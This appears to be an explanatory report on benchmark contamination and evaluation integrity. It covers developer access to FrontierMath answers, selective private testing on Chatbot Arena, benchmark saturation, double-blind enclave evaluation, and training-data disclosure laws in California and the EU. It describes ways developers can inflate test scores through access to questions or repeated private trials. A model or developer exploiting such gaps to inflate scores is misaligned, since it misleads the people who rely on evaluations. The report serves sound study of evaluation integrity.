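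When the o3 score appeared, outsiders believed that no AI company had seen the questions, but OpenAI, which reported the score, had most of the answers. OpenAI also ran the test itself, without Epoch AI's involvement. These facts don't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Knowing what o3 trained on and who owned the benchmark would have helped readers interpret the score.

### What the FrontierMath holdout can detect

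A holdout gives a tester some evidence of whether access to the answers raised a score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had access to by then. In Tiers 1–3, which make up most of the benchmark, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems. The table also includes an earlier result from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

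| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. That is a fair reading, but the comparison is too weak to rule out a modest advantage from access to the solutions. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 15 points either way, so a real ten-point advantage would probably not have been statistically significant.

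In Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never received, probably because those problems are easier. A difference in difficulty that large could hide a gain from OpenAI's access to the other problems. Epoch AI could check by testing models from other developers, who had access to neither group, on the same problems. If those models showed an even larger gap in favour of the held-out problems, OpenAI's models would appear to have benefited from OpenAI's access to the others.

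The holdout in Tiers 1–3 is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI has the problem statements. A developer with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, or try to solve them with a strong model.

The Tier 4 holdout wasn't completely hidden either. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after having trouble with the programming interface, so the 20 held-out Tier 4 problems must have passed through OpenAI's servers, though without their solutions. Epoch AI could keep the problems off DeepSeek's servers when testing DeepSeek-V3.2 because that model's weights are public. For data security, it ran the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A tester can't do the same with a closed model and has to rely on the developer's promise not to store or use the questions.

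Keeping a problem secret also doesn't keep the relevant mathematics from a model. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. This was derivative contamination if the model remembered the preprint from training, or acquired contamination if it looked the preprint up during the test. It may be neither if the benchmark is meant to measure research ability, which includes finding useful old papers.

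### Errors in secret problems

Few people can check a private benchmark for mistakes. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a second review of a random sample had found errors in about 5% of the problems. Later, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed a rate of 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

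Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a still higher final count, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. If the grader had rejected the right answer on all of these problems, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. After the corrections, all models scored higher but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. For a year and a half, then, FrontierMath ranked models roughly correctly but understated how good they were at mathematics.

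More mathematicians would presumably have found more of the errors sooner, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with them. Even publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a mistake. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified were public, for example. One of the ten problems that Epoch AI made public in early 2025 also contained an error, which the group didn't fix until January 2026, although several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

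Benchmark builders don't need to keep the answers to unsolved mathematical problems secret, because nobody knows them. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, stated in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A model has to submit a complete proof, which a computer checks. Anyone can inspect the questions, and there is no answer for a developer to train on. Epoch AI warns that the statements may contain errors, because it had AI translate 18 of them into Lean. Once somebody publishes a proof, that problem becomes useless for testing later models. Few other subjects have open questions whose answers a computer can check.

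### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions from its users. Anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Developers can't train on a prompt that a user hasn't written yet, so direct contamination should be rare.

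In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million comparisons. They found that the leaderboard's organisers gave certain developers an advantage by letting them test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories in that period.

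To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Because the copies were identical, the difference was due to chance, and each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the model's true strength. Real versions also differ from one another, so a company can gain more by picking the best. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

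Private testing also benefits developers by giving them the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all prompts and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Part of the difference came from how often the organisers showed each company's models. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

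Training on these prompts helps a model with similar ones. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test that uses Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. New Arena prompts resemble earlier ones, so a developer with more of the earlier prompts can prepare better. This is distributional contamination, and replacing the questions doesn't prevent it when the new ones come from the same kind of user.

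More than half of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had complained to the organisers about how rarely its own models appeared. They say so in the paper, and the result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on which side a reader favours. They recommend that the organisers publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Both rules concern how a developer used the test, which readers wouldn't learn from a description of the developer's training data.

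### Saturation of private and public benchmarks

Even if private benchmarks can't prevent most kinds of contamination, they might stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 text benchmarks to find out which had become saturated, meaning that they no longer reliably separated the best models. For each benchmark, the team calculated

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

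S = e^(−R²)

S is near 1 when the top five models score so similarly that chance could explain the gap, and near 0 when the gap is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone.

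But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support much of a conclusion. For example, if two of the four had been saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could have been anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The team also compared how saturated the benchmarks were at one point in time, not how quickly they became saturated.

The number of saturated benchmarks depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, an ordinary calculation gives a standard error of about 1.5 points. R is then about 2.8 and S almost zero, so the benchmark separates the models well. Akhtar and colleagues instead used the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This raises the standard error to about 8 points and S to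 0.79, so the same benchmark counts as highly saturated. When they tried the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The benchmarks' order changed little, so the comparison between public and private benchmarks is probably less sensitive to this choice than the number of saturated benchmarks is.

Saturation is also different from contamination. If the top models all score 95% on a test, S could be the same whether the test is private and they have learned the subject or it is public and they have memorised the answers. The study therefore gives builders some reason to doubt that a secret test will stay useful for long, but it doesn't measure whether secrecy keeps the scores accurate until then. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise for any fixed format, though they acknowledge their data can't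 establish the cause.

### How double-blind evaluation works

It is technically possible to test a closed model without showing its developer the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how to run a secret model on a secret test in a secure enclave, a machine that neither the developer nor the tester can look inside. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the enclave's chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory with it.

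Even with encryption, the software inside the enclave could copy the questions and send them out, so both sides need to know exactly what is running. The enclave records the hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Each side compares this signed record, called an attestation, with the hashes of the software it agreed to. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, either side can rebuild the program and work out the right hashes. Whoever checks the attestation also supplies a fresh random number to include in it, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

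The evaluation then goes as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave on a cloud service. The only extra power this gives that side is the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side requests the attestation and checks it.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers.
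4. Each side reads the other's code and approves or rejects it. A tester would reject code that saved the baker question to an outside log, for example. Either side may black out passages that contain trade secrets, as long as the software can confirm that the hidden passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results to one or both of them. The operator then shuts it down.

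The two sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider, which could defeat the protection by working together. The method assumes that they have no good reason to do so. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%.

### The Gemini pilot

A small trial in 2024 tested whether the parts worked together. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to run GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Both the model and the data were already public, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so neither side risked exposing secrets.

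Google DeepMind then tried the method on a model whose weights it does keep secret, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered dangers such as cyberattacks, self-harm and biological weapons, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts, meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined reports that Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the testers could not see the weights.

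In practice, the protection was weaker than the full method would provide. Gemini depends on Google's own code, and rewriting it to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.

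Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so the testers had to trust Google to check a record meant to protect them from Google. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud service, which weakens the assumption that the cloud provider has no reason to cheat, although other manufacturers made the chips. A tester wanting stronger protection could insist on a different cloud provider and an independent verifier. Even so, the testers revealed less than they would have through Google's ordinary interface, where the company would have received their prompts as readable text.

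Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the organisations involved, report no benchmark score. The pilot shows that the procedure can work, but not whether Gemini does better or worse on questions Google has never seen. It also used a single processor, whereas the largest models would need many connected enclaves. The team found that computing power was less of an obstacle than the time spent on legal agreements and code review.

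A benchmark builder could reuse secret questions in one enclave after another without the developers collecting them. An enclave with no internet connection would also stop a model from looking up answers online, although it might still find them in files on the machine. But the attestation covers the software that ran the test, not the model's training data. Google may have trained Gemini on thousands of similar safety prompts beforehand, and AVERI would have had no way to tell. AVERI could find out only if Google let the testers' software search the training data too.

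## What training-data disclosure laws give benchmark builders

Testers may not need a developer's permission, because a law can require disclosure. California and the European Union now make developers publish summaries of their training data. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders, consumers and people whose personal details may be in the data, but benchmark builders can read the summaries too. Whoever wrote the baker question and posted it in a public code repository would want to learn from the summaries whether a model had trained on it.

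### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. The rule is in California's *Civil Code section 3111* and applies to generative AI systems that developers have released since the start of 2022. Before offering such a system to Californians, free or paid, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary has to cover twelve points:

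- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
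- the period over which the data were collected
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether it used synthetic data

Some of these disclosures could help a benchmark builder. A developer describing how it cleaned its data could say whether it removed known benchmarks, and a collection period could show that a question was too new to be in the data. But developers don't have to mention benchmarks. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston counts this among the law's omissions and thinks this information matters more than some of what the law covers, such as the date of first use.

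Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the law covers testing and validation data as well as training data. A developer could therefore list a benchmark among its datasets without revealing whether the model was trained on the questions or only tested on them.

### What three developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to trillions of tokens. The baker question is public, so it may have been included, but its author already knew that. OpenAI describes its data cleaning only as "a variety of techniques" that improve its models. It began collecting data in about 2018 and still does, so the summary doesn't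 help a builder work out which questions are too new to be in a particular model's training data.

Anthropic's statement is longer, but Johnston finds it little more informative. Anthropic gives the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which he thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. It refers readers to each model's system card for the dates of its public data. Johnston checked the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the latest public model when he wrote, and found no collection period. An AI detector also rated the whole statement as machine-written, and the file's title still contained "DRAFT".

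Johnston describes xAI's statement as similarly vague and considers Anthropic's perhaps the best of the three. A benchmark builder couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's to find out whether a model had trained on a given test question, and by Johnston's account xAI's is no more useful for this. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks many other developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies would post, and expects them to base their own statements on it.

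### X.AI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists claims under three amendments to the US Constitution.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and courts can treat a trade secret as property. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI argues that California would take its property by forcing it to publish details about its training datasets. The company says it spent heavily on acquiring varied datasets and that this information is "highly valuable — and kept secret". Its employees sign confidentiality agreements, and only those with an approved reason can access the data. Sokhansanj thinks the claim may be stronger because the law applies to models developed before California passed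 it, when developers could still expect to keep such details secret.

xAI's second argument is that the state is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Under a 1985 Supreme Court case, *Zauderer*, governments can fairly easily require businesses to publish facts that are not controversial. xAI wants courts to limit this rule to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. It also argues that the law singles out certain content, because it exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, and that it touches on a controversial subject, because legislators were partly concerned about bias in AI. Sokhansanj finds the point about exemptions weak and notes that developers don't have to report anything about bias.

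The third claim, under the Fourteenth Amendment, is that the law is too vague to follow. According to PPC Land, xAI asks in its complaint whether a developer could name "the Internet" as its source or would have to list, for example, the Library of Congress. Only a list of specific collections would help benchmark builders choose source material.

California's easiest answer to the trade-secret claim is that the law doesn't require developers to reveal much. Sokhansanj points out that if the attorney general accepts statements like OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would expose any trade secrets. The state could therefore win this part of the case by reading the law in a way that makes the summaries nearly useless to benchmark builders.

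On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against the company during the lawsuit. To get one, a challenger generally has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win. The denial left the law in force but did not decide whether it is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California, together with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. They compare the summary to an ingredient label and stress that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. They also argue that the Ninth Circuit already treats product information that a business must publish as commercial speech, even when it proposes no sale. If the court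 agrees, *Zauderer* could apply.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a second brief arguing that xAI has not shown that the law unduly burdens its speech. The appeal was still pending in late October, according to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026).

A law requiring anyone who advertises a benchmark score to also publish overlap statistics might be easier to defend than AB 2013. It would help prevent deceptive advertising, so it might be valid even under xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer*. It would also reveal fewer trade secrets than a list of sources. However, no court has considered such a law, and a developer could object that overlap has no agreed definition.

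### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission explains in its notice that providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

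*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three sections, covering general information, data sources and data processing. Providers report the size of their data in broad bands. The top band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a provider with 11 trillion tokens reports the same band as one with 100 trillion.

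The form also has a box for the most relevant domain names the provider crawled. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about what a requirement to list the top 10% covers. The woman who wrote the baker question could learn from a full answer whether the developer had crawled the site where she posted it.

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

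| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Crawled websites named | None; lists kinds of site | None; lists kinds of site and endings such as .com | None; lists kinds of site |
| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026, with further training on newer data |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | Unnamed | Grok and unnamed internal models |

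Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, released in dated versions. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin complain in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers mention the archive but not which version they used. If OpenAI had named the version, the baker question's author could have searched it for her page. Finding the page would show that OpenAI had a copy, but not that the copy passed the company's filters.

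Anthropic also used specialised datasets from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which host many benchmarks. This is probably the most relevant detail in the three summaries, but Anthropic doesn't name the datasets. A careful benchmark builder would already assume that AI developers might collect anything on those sites.

The dates are more useful, because they help a builder avoid temporal contamination. If OpenAI's date is right, the original GPT-6 Astra can't have learned about an event in September 2026 from its training data, but the date may not apply to later versions. xAI keeps training Grok 4.5 on newer data, so its June date doesn't limit what the model could have learned about.

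Outsiders can't check the dates, and at least one looks wrong. OpenAI reports that its crawler began collecting data in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. In its California statement, it gave about 2018 as the start of all its data collection. The 2013 date may be a typo.

OpenAI also paid experienced professionals to create practice data based on real office work. Someone writing a benchmark of professional tasks therefore knows that GPT-6 Astra was trained on similar work, but not which formats to avoid. OpenAI names three older models that generated synthetic data, so a builder could test those models for memorised questions that they might have passed on to GPT-6 Astra.

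None of the three companies reports whether it removed benchmark questions from its training data. The form's data-processing section covers how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, and benchmark questions may fall under neither.

Anthropic disclosed more on the EU form than under the California law. The form puts its text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, while the California statement says "billions". It also mentions "acquired physical texts", presumably the books Anthropic bought and scanned, which Johnston found missing from the California statement. Specific questions seem harder to answer vaguely than a request for a high-level summary.

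### How developers have complied

Most providers were slow to publish summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five by 12 January 2026, and Tech Policy Press reported early that year that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not yet published one. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August, a few days after enforcement began.

AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing in its latest count. The missing summaries include those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some models may not need their own, because a provider can sometimes cover several related models with one summary. Some summaries may also exist where nobody has looked. Maynard, who collected summaries independently, notes that no official register exists and that each provider publishes wherever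 it likes.

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, Claude Opus 5 received C and D+, and Grok 4.5 received C for both. The French company Pleias got A+ for both on one of its summaries, and the Swiss consortium's open-data model Apertus got A and A+, so the same form evidently allows a detailed account. But the grades mostly reflect what copyright holders and people with privacy concerns need, so an A doesn't indicate that a model's benchmark scores are free of contamination.

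### Confidential documentation and the Commission's powers

Besides the public summary, the EU requires providers to keep detailed technical documentation and share information with regulators, according to Mondaq. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation should describe where the data came from and how the provider selected and filtered it. Officials can therefore ask for details that a company would not want its competitors to read.

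Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, adds that the AI Office can demand documents and order a company to correct its practices. The office has also opened channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

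This two-tier design resembles selective disclosure, except that the company can't end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. In principle, officials could ask OpenAI how much of a benchmark it had found in GPT-6 Astra's training data, inspect its search method, and publish only a percentage. They would have good reason to ask about tests of dangerous abilities, because providers of the most advanced models must assess the risks their models pose.

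Benchmark builders have no right to make such a request themselves. The woman who wrote the baker question can't send it to the AI Office and get a yes or no, and officials may not pass on a company's confidential documents. She would benefit only if the AI Office chose to investigate overlap and published its findings. The documentation might not contain an overlap figure, since a provider can describe its filters without measuring what they missed.

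### Three gaps in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues explain why disclosure laws may achieve little even when companies obey them. They describe three gaps: between a law's aims and the information it requires, between its written requirements and their enforcement, and between publishing the information and changing how companies behave.

The first of these, the specification gap, is especially wide for benchmarks. No legislator has yet made reliable test scores an aim of a training-data law, so Shen and colleagues treat them as a possible future aim. The nearest existing rule is Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act, which requires training data to be as free of errors as possible. Officials could count a benchmark question in the training data as an error.

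That reading would not help benchmark builders much. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as those in health care and criminal justice, not to general-purpose models as such. 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, if test questions were banned from the training data, a benchmark builder would not know which ones had ended up there anyway.

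Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, the same comparison that California's supporters make in court. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling. Training-data disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in juice but nobody can reliably work out from a model's answers what it trained on.

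AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own. The attorney general could probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private party could sue only if the missing disclosure had cost it money, and could not collect penalties. A benchmark builder who suspected that a summary was false would have trouble showing such a loss. A developer that disclosed everything might attract a much more expensive copyright suit. The EU's fines are large enough to matter to any company, but officials still need to find out whether a summary is true.

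Companies may also respond to a law without improving anything, which Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. In its California statement, OpenAI similarly says that the data "may" include copyrighted and personal material, which would be true whatever the data contained. If a law required developers to mention benchmarks, they could all write that their data may include public test questions. To prevent this, legislators would have to ask for a figure for each benchmark.

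Such a figure would still depend on how the developer counts matches, and Shen and colleagues warn that developers could get around a rule based on shared word sequences. A law would therefore have to specify more than one search method, or let officials choose the methods and change them as developers adapt.

### Why developers chose the data

Will Orr makes a different criticism, that even a much more detailed summary would leave out how and why a developer chose its data. Developers work partly by trial and error, but afterwards they describe the process as orderly. Orr gives the example that outsiders don't know how the leading companies' web crawlers prioritise pages, and he cites research suggesting that such prioritisation can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages.

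Orr is mainly concerned with whose work and interests developers take into account, but his criticism also applies to benchmarks. A developer that chose its mixture of web text by benchmark score could publish every source and its exact proportion without revealing that it chose them this way. To find out, readers would need a record of the rejected mixtures and their scores, which developers have a commercial reason to keep secret.

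His argument is less convincing for direct contamination. If the baker question and its answer are in the training data, the question's author can remove it from her benchmark without knowing why the developer collected it. A better list of the data's contents would be enough for her purpose.

### Summaries as a first step

Defenders of disclosure laws accept that the summaries are modest but see them as a start. In an essay supporting AB 2013, Tech Policy Press points out that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades before the law required them. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* takes a similar view of the EU template. The group is disappointed by the broad size bands but welcomes the requirement that providers cover every stage of training. Full coverage matters for benchmarks because practice tasks in post-training can raise scores substantially.

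Some evidence supports this view. The number of EU summaries researchers could find rose from five to 80 in less than a year, and the leading companies now publish dates and the names of some sources in a common format. The AI Office can also revise the template. But companies may get used to giving vague answers first, as Goodwin's prediction about California suggests, and officials who accept those answers for years will find it harder to demand more.

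A few additions would make the EU summaries much more useful to benchmark builders. Providers could name the version of Common Crawl they used and give a cut-off date for each stage of training. For each benchmark score they advertise, they could also report how much the benchmark overlaps with the training data and how they searched for that overlap. These additions would reveal much less than a full list of crawled websites.

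Companies could provide most of this without a new law. The EU form ends with an optional box for other information about data processing, where a provider could report its overlap statistics. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave no information there.
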